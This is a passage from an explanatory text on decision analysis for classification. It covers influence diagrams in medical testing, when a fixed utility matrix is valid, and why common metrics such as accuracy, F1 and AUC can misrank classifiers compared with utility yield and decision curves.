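The states of the nodes combine into 186,624 scenarios, and the test decisions alone allow about 2.44 × 10^11 strategies. The policy table for treatment has 15,552 columns, most of them for impossible situations, such as a result from a test that nobody ordered. Luque and colleagues wrote an algorithm that turns these tables into a small tree showing only what can happen under the best strategy. The tests it recommends are:

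| | CT scan positive | CT scan negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring costs | Needle aspiration, EBUS and EUS | PET, EBUS and EUS |
| Including costs | Needle aspiration, then EBUS if negative | EBUS |

The strategy that ignores costs adds a mediastinoscopy when the needle aspiration or PET is positive but both ultrasounds are negative, or when the needle aspiration or PET is negative and the ultrasounds disagree. In the strategy that includes costs, the last test determines the treatment, with chemoradiotherapy after a positive result and surgery after a negative one.

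The class threshold helps to explain these strategies. According to the paper's figures, and allowing for deaths from treatment, patients can expect the following QALYs:

| | Malignant nodes | Healthy nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 1.12 | 5.62 |
| Chemoradiotherapy | 1.23 | 2.59 |

A patient wrongly denied surgery loses about three QALYs, while one operated on in vain loses only about a tenth of a QALY. When treatment costs are included, chemoradiotherapy is better only if the probability of malignant nodes is above about 0.91. A positive PET scan raises this probability to about 0.84 after a positive CT scan and 0.72 after a negative one. PET alone therefore cannot change the treatment, and it costs €1,290. A positive EBUS after a negative CT scan raises the probability to 0.97, which does change the treatment. For patients with a negative CT scan, EBUS is worth about €810 and costs €620.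 PET can still help in combination with other tests, and the strategy that ignores costs uses it that way.

Luque and colleagues also checked how much the results depend on uncertain parameters. For each parameter, they calculated the value of perfect information, which is the average gain from knowing the parameter's exact value before choosing a strategy. This was below 0.01 QALY for every parameter except the specificity of EBUS after a negative CT scan. They had set that specificity at 0.995, but the best strategy changes at about 0.99, where EBUS gives twice as many false alarms and its value for patients with a negative CT scan falls to about €460, less than it costs.

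They then calculated how likely the uncertainty about each parameter was to change the best strategy. The most influential parameters were the life expectancies of patients with malignant nodes who survive chemoradiotherapy or surgery. The estimates are 1.25 and 1.17 QALYs, and either could be wrong by almost 0.4. If the figure for surgery were 1.28, surgery would be the better treatment for everyone when costs are ignored, and no test would have any value. Luque and colleagues nevertheless consider their strategy robust except to the specificity of EBUS. The low values of perfect information support their conclusion, because choosing the wrong strategy due to an error in one of these parameters would do patients little harm on average. But an analysis of one parameter at a time cannot show what happens when several are wrong together.

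The only expert who judged the recommendations was Disdier, the pneumologist who had helped build the model. Disdier agreed with the treatments but would have repeated some tests. The advice to use needle aspiration after a positive CT scan was surprising because it differed from current practice. Disdier thought specialists should discuss it, since this cheap test could spare many patients an expensive EBUS. The study did not measure patient outcomes, so it shows which strategy is best if the model is right, but not whether patients would live longer.

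### Valuing information for its own sake

MEDIASTINET includes the treatment because tests help patients only by guiding treatment. Corrales, Ríos Insua and González (2025) left treatment out of *A decision analysis model for colorectal cancer screening*. In their diagram, the doctor chooses a screening test based on a person's risk factors and then decides whether to perform a colonoscopy. The utility rises as results reduce uncertainty about cancer and falls with cost and discomfort. They left out long-term outcomes mainly because they wanted to compare new screening devices, for which long-term data are scarce.

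This approach can give strange advice. For someone with a 10% probability of cancer, the model recommends FIT but no colonoscopy, even if FIT is positive and the probability rises to 71%. Corrales and colleagues explain that FIT has already provided so much information that a colonoscopy would not be worth its cost. But the value of a colonoscopy depends on what the doctor would do next for a patient who probably has cancer, and the diagram has no node for that. *Incentivising Personalised Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2025), a later paper that builds on the model, uses a more conventional rule that recommends a stool DNA test above a certain probability of cancer and a colonoscopy after any positive result.

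Corrales and colleagues also simulated test results for about 340,000 people, 218 of whom had cancer. An age-based program like the current one found 78 of the cancers and cost €7.24 per person. Following the model's recommendations found 97 but cost €44.62 per person. When the number of available tests was limited, following them found 83 and cost €12.81 per person.

### Evidence from patients

Jiang, Wells and colleagues (2019), in *A clinical decision support system learned from data to personalize treatment recommendations*, compared an influence diagram's advice with patients' outcomes. Their system, DPAC, recommends which of six breast cancer treatments to use to prevent the cancer from spreading within five years. They used the records of 6,726 patients, repeatedly learning the diagram from four fifths of them and testing its advice on the rest. When the chemotherapy decision matched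 DPAC's advice, 93.8% of patients remained free of metastasis for five years, compared with 87.2% of the others.

This difference doesn't prove that the advice was good. According to DPAC, chemotherapy increases the risk of metastasis for many patients whose lymph nodes are free of cancer. But doctors may have given chemotherapy to patients who looked worse in ways that are missing from the records. Those patients would do worse on average, and DPAC's estimates would wrongly attribute this to the chemotherapy. They would also count as patients who went against the advice, so the evaluation would have the same bias. Jiang and colleagues warn about such hidden common causes and say that DPAC needs further evaluation before use in practice. They add that their data come from a single site and that more than half of breast cancer recurrences happen after five years.

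Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers ran a randomized trial of TREAT, a system that advises hospital doctors on antibiotics. *A Causal Probabilistic Network for Optimal Treatment of Bacterial Infections* (Leibovici, Fishman and colleagues, 2000) describes the network behind TREAT, which calculates which bacteria probably caused an infection. It then ranks the antibiotics by the expected gain in life expectancy minus a penalty that includes side effects and future resistance. Doctors have to choose the first antibiotic before laboratory cultures identify the bacteria, because waiting would be dangerous. About a third of patients with severe infections received an inappropriate drug.

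In the trial, TREAT increased the share of appropriate first treatments and shortened hospital stays. Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013), in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*, later examined survival among 1,683 patients at one of the hospitals. After six months, 74% of patients in the TREAT group were alive, compared with 71% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.2). Among patients whose treatment followed TREAT's advice, 77% were alive (P = 0.04). This comparison is less reliable because the doctors decided when to follow the advice, and the patients they followed it for may have been healthier to begin with.

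## When can everything that follows be summarised in one number?

So far the factory has used the same four utilities for every component, although each one stands for a whole diagram of breakages, claims and remedies. This saves a lot of work, because nobody wants to go through the diagram separately for thousands of components. But a fixed number such as U_01 = −335 can replace the diagram only under three conditions, on top of the axioms that justify replacing any branch with a number:

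- Given the true class and the assigned class, the expected final utility does not depend on anything else the factory knows about the component.
- The classification of one component does not affect what happens to the others.
- The people who decide later still follow the policies they followed when someone calculated the average.

### Utilities that differ between items

Let x stand for everything the factory knows about a component when it assigns the class. Averaging over the whole diagram gives

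EU(i | x) = Σ_j P(j | x) Σ_z P(z | i, j, x) U(i, j, z, x)

The inner sum, U_ij(x), is the earlier formula for U_ij applied to components with features x. The factory can use a single matrix for all components if U_ij(x) is the same for every x. This is true if the end results are independent of the features given both classes, so that P(z | i, j, x) = P(z | i, j), and if the utility of an end result does not depend directly on x. The missing arrow from item features to breakage in the factory's diagram represents part of this assumption.

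Suppose now that the factory knows from its order book whether a device will go to an industrial customer or a hobbyist. A breakdown at an industrial site is far more expensive. With constructed figures, U_01 is −635 for industrial customers and −35 for hobbyists. Half of the components go to each group, whatever their durability, so the average is still −335. For components with p_1 = 0.10, the expected utilities are:

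| Customer | Class 0 | Class 1 | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial (U_01 = −635) | −50 | −15 | 1 |
| Hobbyist (U_01 = −35) | 10 | −15 | 0 |
| Averaged matrix (U_01 = −335) | −20 | −15 | 1 |

With the averaged matrix, the factory assigns class 1 to all these components and gets a utility of −15 for each. With separate utilities, it assigns class 0 to the hobbyists' components, and the average utility rises to (−15 + 10)/2 = −2.5. The class threshold is 0.059 for industrial customers and 0.2 for hobbyists, compared with 0.091 for the averaged matrix. Below 0.059 or above 0.2, the factory assigns the right class to every customer's components even with the averaged matrix.

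The average is a mistake only because the factory knows the kind of customer before it classifies the components. If it took orders afterwards, the kind of customer would be one more uncertain event, and −335 would be correct.

Even then, the average for U_01 must be taken over short-durability components only. Suppose that 80% of short-durability components and 20% of long-durability ones go to industrial customers, perhaps because an older production line supplies them. Industrial customers still receive half of all components, but U_01 is 0.8 × (−635) + 0.2 × (−35) = −515, not the equal-weight average of −335. If the 80% also holds among short-durability components with p_1 = 0.08, all components with that p_1 belong in class 1, whereas using −335 would put them in class 0.

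Some differences between items are harmless, because shifting or rescaling all four utilities never changes the choice. For example, if one component costs 20 more to make than another, the two still have the same class threshold.

Elkan gives a benefit matrix for credit card transactions in which the entries depend on the amount, m dollars. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs m, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02m. The bank should therefore refuse a transaction if the probability of fraud is above

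(20 + 0.02m) / (40 + 1.02m)

This threshold is about 0.40 for a $10 transaction, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000. If the probability of fraud is 0.05, the bank should approve the $100 transaction and refuse the $1,000 one.

The bank knows the amount of a transaction, but costs are often uncertain. In *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, Zadrozny and Elkan studied how to learn to estimate both costs and probabilities for each new item. They point out that the two are not independent in general, which makes it difficult to estimate the costs without bias. The older production line is an example of this dependence.

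In *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) trained six kinds of model on nine public datasets covering fraud, direct marketing, customer churn and credit scoring. They trained each kind twice, once with each item's own costs and once with the average cost matrix. The models with item-specific costs saved 32% to 40% compared with the cheapest policy of treating every item alike, and those with average costs saved 29% to 35%. One neural network saved 34% either way. On measures that ignore costs, the item-specific models were usually slightly worse, as expected of models that accept more cheap mistakes to avoid expensive ones. The experiment varied only the costs used in training, so it did not test the factory's method above, which keeps the same probabilities and gives each kind of customer its own threshold.

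When utilities vary between items, Dyrland and colleagues recommend evaluating a classifier by assessing the utilities for each item and adding up the resulting scores.

### Items that compete for the same resource

Suppose the service desk would like to repair every device with easy damage, but the repair shop can take only 20 devices a week. The factory makes 1,000 components a week with p_1 = 0.10. If it puts them all in class 0, it can expect 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 claims with easy damage. The shop repairs 20 of these devices, which saves 175 each, and the desk refunds the rest. Ignoring chance variation from week to week, the totals are:

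| Components in class 0 | Expected utility per week |
|---|---|
| None | −15,000 |
| 408 | −13,541 |
| All 1,000 | −16,500 |

The best plan is to put 408 components in class 0, just enough to fill the shop, and the other 592 in class 1, although nobody can tell the two groups apart. Each of the first 408 has an expected utility of about −11.4 in class 0, which is better than the −15 it would have in class 1. Any further component would have −20 in class 0, because repairing its device would take a place from another device. No fixed value of U_01 leads to this plan. With U_01 = −249.25 the factory would put all the components in class 0, and with U_01 = −335 it would put none there.

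Updating the matrix every week makes matters worse. After a week with everything in class 0, the manager finds that the shop repaired 20 of 49 easy cases and calculates an average U_01 of −300. This is below −285, so the next week everything goes into class 1. The shop is then empty, U_01 appears to be −249.25, and everything goes back into class 0.

The manager can often solve such a problem by adding a charge, which economists call a shadow price, for each component's use of the shared resource. If the manager adds 73 to the cost of every repair, an easy repair saves 102 instead of 175, and U_01 becomes −335 + 0.49 × 102 ≈ −285. The two classes now tie at p_1 = 0.10, and the manager can assign components to class 0 until the shop is full. The right price depends on all the components made that week, so it has to change when the mix changes.

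Sometimes the limit applies to the class itself. For example, the factory may have a limited number of high-end devices to put short-durability components in. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) describes the usual approach, which takes the probabilities from a classifier and then chooses the classes of all the items together to minimise the total expected cost within the limit. With two classes, this means ranking the items by how much assigning each one to class 1 would reduce the expected cost.

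The item most likely to belong to class 1 doesn't always come first. Suppose one place is left in a high-end device. Assigning an industrial customer's component with p_1 = 0.10 to class 1 would raise its expected utility from −50 to −15, a gain of 35. Assigning a hobbyist's component with p_1 = 0.25 to class 1 would raise its expected utility from 2.5 to 15, a gain of only 12.5. The industrial customer's component should get the place.

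Researchers in fraud detection, direct marketing and customer churn have long known about limited capacity. According to *A new perspective on classification* (2022), however, existing cost-sensitive methods did not account for it when training a classifier, and the paper aimed to do so.

Dyrland and colleagues rule out utilities that depend on how many items fall in each cell of the confusion matrix. They argue that no single classification could be valued until all of them were done, and that such a dependence would be a source of bias in virtually every problem they can think of. But when a repair shop is full, the dependence is real rather than a bias, and a single classification has no fixed value of its own. The same is true for a small workshop that could survive one refund this month but not three.

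### Later policies that change

The value −249.25 assumes that the desk repairs easy cases and refunds hard ones. Let R be the cost of a refund, which has been 475. With a technician who is always right, this policy is best as long as R is between 300 and 800, and then

U_01 = −149.5 − 0.21R

Suppose the factory can now resell returned devices, which lowers R to 200. The formula gives U_01 = −191.5, but refunds are now cheaper than even the easy repairs. If the desk refunds every claim, U_01 is −142.5. A component with p_1 = 0.13 then belongs in class 0, but a manager who kept the old formula would put it in class 1.

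Nobody could work this out from −249.25 alone, because that number is the value of the policy the desk chose and leaves out the options it turned down. If prices, procedures or staff change, the manager needs the diagram again.

A later policy can also violate the first condition. If the desk always gives industrial customers a refund but repairs hobbyists' devices when it can, U_01 differs between the two groups even if their breakdowns cost the same.

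### Where should the diagram stop?

The smaller numbers that make up the −335 are themselves averages. The cost of 100 for a breakage without a claim, for example, averages over customers who would never have bought anything again and customers who would have placed a large order. The factory will also spend the money it earns, which has further consequences. If every end result has consequences of its own, where should the diagram stop?

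Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, calls this the problem of small worlds. As an extreme idealization, Savage imagines that a person makes a single decision in life, which is how to live. The decisions that people actually analyze are small parts of that one. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. The outcomes are less certain than they seem, because the value of the convertible depends on whether a vacation in a warm place works out, and the value of the money depends on illness and inflation.

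A consequence in the small world is therefore an uncertain act in the larger one. Savage adds that a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases, and suggests representing it by the best of them. The factory does the same when it gives a claim the utility of the best remedy.

Savage then asks when the small analysis agrees with the large one. A person's choices in the small world may satisfy all the axioms and still imply the wrong probabilities. Suppose a convertible is worth 30 to Jones if next summer is dry and 10 if it is wet, and Jones thinks both equally likely, so it is worth 20 on average. A ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is dry is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to Jones. A ticket that wins it in a lottery with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14, so Jones takes the first ticket. Someone who treated "a convertible" as a prize of fixed value would conclude that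 Jones thinks a dry summer is more than 70% likely. The exact implied probability is 15/20 = 75%, but Jones's actual probability is 50%.

To rule this out, Savage requires that for any two consequences f and f′ and any small-world event B,

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

The average difference in value between two prizes must not depend on which event determined the prize. The numbers drawn in an ordinary lottery satisfy this condition because they have nothing to do with the rest of a person's life. The weather does not satisfy it when one prize is a convertible, because a convertible's value depends on the weather. Savage admits he has no practical test for the condition and calls this "ground for caution". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's modern followers apply his theory everywhere, although Savage called it "preposterous" to use it outside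 a small world.

The philosopher James Joyce took up the problem in a 1999 book on causal decision theory. In one of its chapters, Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, credits Richard Jeffrey's theory with a neat solution. Jeffrey defines the value of an act A as

V(A) = Σ_s P(s | A) V(A and s)

V(A and s) is the same kind of average, taken over any finer division of s. By the law of total expectation, V(A) is therefore the same however finely one divides the states. The factory can use two states for a component or a hundred, as long as the numbers are consistent.

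Joyce wanted causal decision theory to have this property too. David Lewis's version uses complete hypotheses about how everything the person cares about depends on the act, which are too detailed for any human being to think through. Lewis accepts a coarser set of states if it is "rich". *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that in a rich set, adding a full causal hypothesis to an act and a state does not change their value. This is close to the first condition on U_ij, which also requires that further knowledge make no difference. Reuben Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) answers Joyce by replacing Lewis's complete hypotheses with causal graphs, which people can handle.

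Under these results, the small and large calculations agree for someone whose numbers are already consistent. They don't help a manager who has guessed −335, because working out the details may show that the guess was wrong. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts this and proposes starting with a small model and enlarging it over time. On Savage's ideal view, by contrast, a person has already taken every consideration into account implicitly, so spelling one out cannot change the decision. One objection to the paper's proposal is that a person might choose an act now and, after further thought, prefer another that together with the first would guarantee a loss. The reply is that nobody who had already committed to the first act would then take the second.

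It makes sense to extend the diagram only while more detail could change the choice. Suppose the manager wonders whether to add a node for bad reviews after a claim. If the desk refunds everything, U_01 is −335 and a component with p_1 = 0.10 belongs in class 1. Bad reviews can only lower U_01, so the manager can leave them out for this component. But if the desk chooses well, U_01 is −249.25 and the component belongs in class 0. Bad reviews, like the cost of an inspection, would then reverse the choice if they cost more than about 51 per claim. In that case they are worth studying, unless the study would cost more than it could save.

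The manager can always leave out consequences that are the same whichever class the factory assigns. But the rule, like evaluating tests one at a time, can miss details that are each too small to change the choice but would change it together. The manager can also apply the rule only to details that someone has thought of.

### What is valuable in itself?

It also helps to know which nodes need utilities of their own. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a principle that connects utilities to the causal graph. It uses conditional value, which is the extra value of x when y is already given:

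u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

According to the principle, given a variable's direct effects, its conditional value can depend on its causes but not on anything else in the graph. The principle mirrors the independence rule for chance nodes, with causes and effects swapped.

In Vassend's example, an antibiotic may relieve a patient's symptoms or cause an adverse reaction. Both affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare, and some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. If we know whether the patient gets relief and whether there is a reaction, the risk factor makes no difference to the value of giving the drug. The risk factor still matters to the doctor's decision, because the doctor doesn't know whether a reaction will follow. The principle restricts the utilities of given outcomes, but expected utilities can still depend on the risk factor through the probabilities.

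If the principle holds, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable:

u(total) = Σ_i u(X_i | direct effects of X_i)

With Vassend's illustrative numbers, high welfare adds 100, relief adds 10, and the drug itself adds 5 when it brings relief without a reaction. A patient with all three and a short stay has a total of 115. If each of the graph's eight variables has two states, there are 256 combinations to value. Valuing each variable given its direct effects instead takes at most 64 judgments.

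A variable whose term is always zero matters only through its effects and needs no value node. Every other variable gets one, with arrows from the variable and its direct effects. In the factory, a breakage without a claim is bad only because of the lost sales. The manager could add a chance node for whether the customer returns, with arrows from breakage and claim, and assign the cost of the lost sales to that node. The breakage must then have no cost of its own, or the manager would count the lost sales twice.

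The principle applies only to graphs that contain every shared effect of any two variables, a requirement that Vassend calls value sufficiency. For example, someone may think that the value of drinking orange juice does not depend on whether they take a certain medicine, until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. The graph then needs a node for the side effect. Nobody can be sure that a graph includes every shared effect, so Vassend treats value sufficiency as a tentative assumption.

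Vassend derives the principle from three premises: a variable's indirect effects add nothing to its conditional value once its direct effects are given, changing one part of the graph does not change the utilities in the unaffected parts, and an intervention's value depends only on its causal effects. The principle is less strict than the last premise suggests. It lets a variable's causes affect its value, so someone who judges an act by its motive can accept it.

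A person who cares about equality is a harder case. They may value one stranger's income differently depending on another's, even if the two incomes have no effect in common. A defender of the principle could add "inequality" to the graph as a shared effect. But if any preference can justify a new node, the principle rules out very little. Adding regret to the outcomes in Allais's lotteries creates the same problem.

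The principle is more useful when a diagram changes. If someone fixes a variable by intervening, they have to reassess only the terms of its direct causes. Adding a missing effect means assessing only the effect's own term and reassessing those of its direct causes. For example, when the manager adds the node for returning customers, the sale price and the repair costs can stay as they are. U_01 combines all these amounts with the probabilities of the end results, so the manager still has to recalculate it from the diagram.

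## How much do errors in the utilities matter?

For the component with p_1 = 0.10, an error of 50 in U_01 is enough to change the best class. But the same error often makes no difference when the factory chooses which classifier to use on thousands of components.

To compare classifiers, developers run each one on test items whose true classes they know. The confusion matrix C_ij gives the share of test items for which the classifier chose class i and the true class was j. Each of those items brings the utility U_ij, so the average per item is

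utility yield = Σ_ij U_ij C_ij

Dyrland and colleagues give the factory two candidate classifiers, A and B:

| Class assigned | True class | Utility | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1 | −335 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | −35 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 165 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Utility yield | | | 3.5 | −3.5 |

A earns 3.5 per component and B loses 3.5, because more of B's mistakes are the expensive kind. Yet B has an accuracy of 0.75 and A only 0.62, and B also scores higher on most other common measures. In the medical version of the example, patients diagnosed with A live seven months longer on average.

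One common measure, specificity, does favor A. Here it is the share of short-durability components labeled correctly, which is 0.70 for A and 0.64 for B. But specificity is no more reliable as a guide. Dyrland and colleagues give a second set of gains for which B has the higher yield, 7.3 to 4.7, even though the specificities are the same.

### How wrong can the matrix be?

Subtracting B's yield from A's gives

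0.03 (U_11 − U_01) − 0.16 (U_00 − U_10)

Out of 100 components, A gets three more of the short-durability ones right than B does, and B gets 16 more of the long-durability ones right than A does. A is therefore better if mislabeling a short-durability component loses more than 16/3, or about 5.3, times as much utility as mislabeling a long-durability one. With the original matrix it loses ten times as much, so U_01 would have to rise above about −102 for B to be better.

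The different assumptions about refunds, repairs and inspections gave values of U_01 between −335 and −142.5, and A beats B with all of them. A manager who only has to choose between these two can do without most of the influence diagram. (The order book could still matter. For hobbyists' devices, where U_01 was −35, B is better.)

The ranking is more sensitive to U_10, the utility of the other mistake. If U_10 were −79 instead of −35, the ranking would reverse, because A makes this mistake with 23 components in 100 and B with only 7. An error of 44 in this minor-looking entry can thus do more harm than an error of 200 in U_01. It makes sense to spend the most effort on estimating the entries where the two confusion matrices differ most. Changing one entry at a time can still miss errors that matter only in combination, as in the sensitivity analysis of MEDIASTINET.

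The manager in the story chooses A, but nobody mentions the better option of assigning class 1 to every component, which yields 0.5 × (−35) + 0.5 × 165 = 65. In their companion paper, Dyrland and colleagues recommend treating a classifier's output as evidence about the class, much as a doctor treats a test result. When A outputs "long", the component has short durability with probability 0.15/0.42, or about 0.36. For B the probability is about 0.30. Both are far above the class threshold of 0.091, so the factory should assign class 1 whatever the classifier outputs, unless it runs out of high-end devices. To be useful here, a classifier would need a finer output that could identify components with p_1 below 0.091.

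### Averaging several possible matrices

Suppose the manager doesn't know whether the service desk will choose remedies well, which makes U_01 −249.25, or refund every claim, which makes it −335. If both are equally likely, the manager can use the average, about −292. In general, if matrix U^(a) is correct with probability q_a, the matrix to use is

Û_ij = Σ_a q_a U^(a)_ij

This works because expected utility is a weighted sum, so averaging over the matrices first or the classes first gives the same result. For the component with p_1 = 0.10, class 0 has an expected utility of −11.4 with one matrix and −20 with the other. The average is −15.7, the same as with the averaged matrix, and class 1 is slightly better at −15.

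The formula assumes that knowing the true class would not change the probability that each matrix is correct. If it would, as with the older production line, each entry needs matrix probabilities conditional on its own true class.

The manager must also still be unsure how the desk behaves when making the choice. Someone who found out beforehand could choose class 0 in one case and class 1 in the other, which would give −13.2 on average, a gain of about 1.8. Finding out would not improve the choice between A and B, because A is better in both cases.

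Later decisions need the same care. Suppose a refund will cost either 200 or 750, with equal probability, and the desk will know which when a claim arrives. Putting the average cost of 475 into the diagram gives a U_01 of −249.25 again. But at 200 the desk would refund every claim, for a U_01 of −142.5, and at 750 it would repair the easy cases, for −307. The manager should solve the diagram for each possible cost and average the results, which gives the correct value of −224.75.

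The matrices must also be in the same units. Dyrland and colleagues usually rescale a matrix so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1. If the manager did this separately to the matrices for industrial customers and hobbyists before averaging them, the class threshold would be 0.135 instead of 0.091, because rescaling hides how much more is at stake with industrial customers.

If we have no information about which class or mistake matters more, the average matrix treats the two classes alike, and the utility yield ranks classifiers exactly as accuracy does. Dyrland and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the natural measure in this case. But few people know so little about their utilities. For example, a manager who knows only that breaking an expensive device is several times worse than wasting a good component has a reason not to use accuracy.

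### A simulation of wrong utilities

If small errors in the utilities often led to the wrong classifier, people might do better with a standard measure that needs no utilities. Dyrland and colleagues tested this with a simulation. Each round had four steps:

- Draw a "true" utility matrix, scaled from 0 to 1, in which a correct label is never worse than a wrong one.
- Add a random error to each entry.
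- Draw confusion matrices for two classifiers tested on the same mix of classes.
- Check whether the wrong utilities, and each of several common measures, put the two classifiers in the right order.

In a million samples, accuracy misranked 8.7% of the pairs, the fewest among the common measures. Utilities with errors of standard deviation 0.1 misranked 4%. The share of misranked pairs grew roughly in proportion to the size of the errors. Utilities with errors still did better than all the common measures up to a standard deviation of about 0.15 or 0.25, depending on how the true matrices were distributed.

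These percentages depend on what the simulation assumed to be typical. In the main version, the true utility matrices were spread evenly over a diagram of possible matrices, and drawing the diagram differently would make different matrices common. In a second version, the true matrices clustered around the one for which accuracy is the correct metric. Every mix of classes was equally likely, and the classifiers were generally good: the median share of each class that they labeled correctly was 0.85. Dyrland and colleagues acknowledge that a precise answer would need a survey of real classification problems, which nobody has done.

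The errors were also independent of each other and centered on the true values. Real errors may all go in one direction, for instance if a manager forgets that some customers never come back. The simulation also counted every reversal equally, although ranking two nearly equal classifiers in the wrong order loses almost no utility.

An average of 4% can also be misleading for a particular pair. The factory's utilities span 500, so an error of 0.1 on the simulation's scale is an error of 50. An error of that size in U_01 is far too small to reverse the order of A and B, but lowering U_10 by 50 is enough to reverse it. The result supports using rough utilities in general, but people should still check how much error their own comparison can tolerate.

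### Why precision, F1 and the area under the curve fail

On a fixed test set, the shares of the two classes are the same for every classifier, so the two correct entries of the confusion matrix determine the other two. The utility yield is then a constant plus

(U_00 − U_10) C_00 + (U_11 − U_01) C_11

Each additional correct label therefore adds a fixed amount. Accuracy has this form with equal weights, and specificity has it with no weight on class 0. Each ranks all classifiers correctly for some utility matrix.

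Precision is the share of items assigned to a class that really belong to it. For class 0 it is C_00 / (C_00 + C_01). The F1 measure combines precision with recall, another name for sensitivity, by taking their harmonic mean. With f_1 as the share of class 1 in the test set, these become

precision = C_00 / (C_00 − C_11 + f_1)

F1 = 2C_00 / (C_00 − C_11 + 1)

In both, the value of one more correct label depends on the rest of the confusion matrix. At A's F1 of 0.59, one more correct label on a long-durability component raises the score 2.4 times as much as one on a short-durability component. At B's F1 of 0.77, the ratio is 1.6. But the factory's gains from a component don't depend on how well the classifier did on the others. Dyrland and colleagues conclude that, whatever the utilities, such measures will rank some pairs of classifiers wrongly.

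The area under the curve (AUC) applies to classifiers that output a score. The receiver operating characteristic curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of positive items that the classifier finds against the share of negative items that it wrongly flags. The area under it is the probability that a random positive item has a higher score than a random negative one. A factory uses only one cut-off, however. If class 0 counts as positive, the best point on the curve is where its slope equals

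(U_11 − U_01) f_1 / [(U_00 − U_10) f_0]

which is 10 for the factory. If one classifier's curve lies entirely above another's, it is at least as good for any utilities. If the curves cross, the one with the smaller area may be better at the point that matters.

Defenders of the AUC reply that it was never meant to measure usefulness. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures and recommend always reporting the AUC, because it shows how well a model separates patients with and without a disease. They add that no value of the AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. For example, dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even if doctors then treated nobody. Dyrland and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to anyone who uses the AUC to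 choose a classifier. Van Calster and colleagues don't defend F1, the only measure that failed both of their criteria. These were that the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and that a measure should either take proper account of the harm from mistakes or leave it out.

Precision is easier to defend when the number of positive labels is fixed. If the factory has exactly K places to fill in high-end devices, each additional short-durability component among the K removes one false positive and one false negative. Flores and colleagues show that in this situation, precision for class 1 ranks classifiers exactly as their total costs do, whatever the cost ratio.

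A more general defense comes from people who organize benchmarks and don't know how the results will be used. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) treats precision, F1 and many other measures as one family. Each measure gives the four possible outcomes non-negative importance weights, and the score is the share of the total importance that belongs to correct outcomes. These measures satisfy a set of axioms for sensible rankings. But because they measure a share rather than a total, a classifier can raise its precision by assigning the class to fewer items, and the factory's income may fall as a result. The paper also warns that F1 sometimes ranks classifiers exactly as precision alone or recall alone would, and so fails to balance the two.

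The two sides also disagree about balanced accuracy, which is the fraction of each class labeled correctly, averaged over the classes. On a single test set, it is a utility yield with weights inversely proportional to the class proportions. Dyrland and colleagues reject it because those weights change with the class proportions, which amounts to assuming that a class is valuable because it is rare.

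### When nobody can name the utilities

Many people can't give four utilities but can say roughly how many false alarms they would accept to catch one real case. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, uses only this ratio. If t is the class threshold, a model's net benefit is

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t/(1 − t)

Böttcher and Felder show that net benefit is the value of a free test to someone who would otherwise treat nobody, in units of the benefit of treating one ill patient. With class 1 as the positive class, the factory's utility yield is −160 + 500 × net benefit, where −160 is the yield of assigning class 0 to everything.

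A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, together with the net benefits of treating everyone and treating nobody. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0. For the factory:

| Class threshold | Classifier A | Classifier B | Class 1 for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.091 | 0.327 | 0.313 | 0.450 |
| 0.3 | 0.251 | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.250 | 0 |

The last column exposes the option that the manager overlooked. B is the best choice for thresholds between about 0.30 and 0.82, and A is never the best choice. (These classifiers output only labels. With a model that outputs probabilities, the labels change with the threshold.)

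Van Calster and colleagues apply the method to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, which helps in choosing between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40% for advanced surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumors, using ADNEX at this threshold would spare 296 women with benign tumors the advanced surgery but miss 20 malignant tumors. At nine to one, sparing 296 women is worth as much as detecting about 33 malignant tumors, so using the model is better than giving everyone advanced surgery, with a net benefit of 0.44 against 0.43. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than advanced surgery for everyone or for no one across the whole range from 5% to 40%, so the clinicians didn't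 need to agree on a threshold to decide that it was useful.

The same data show how misleading a measure can be when it ignores the relative harms of different errors. ADNEX underestimated the risk in these patients, who had 23% more malignant tumors than it predicted. Correcting the probabilities made accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold markedly worse.

Decision curves can cross, and a developer may then want a single score. One can get it by averaging over thresholds. Let c be the threshold, and let a false positive cost c and a false negative 1 − c. Suppose an item is positive and the model gives it probability s. The user will wrongly label it negative at every threshold above s, so the total cost over all thresholds is

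∫ from s to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)²/2

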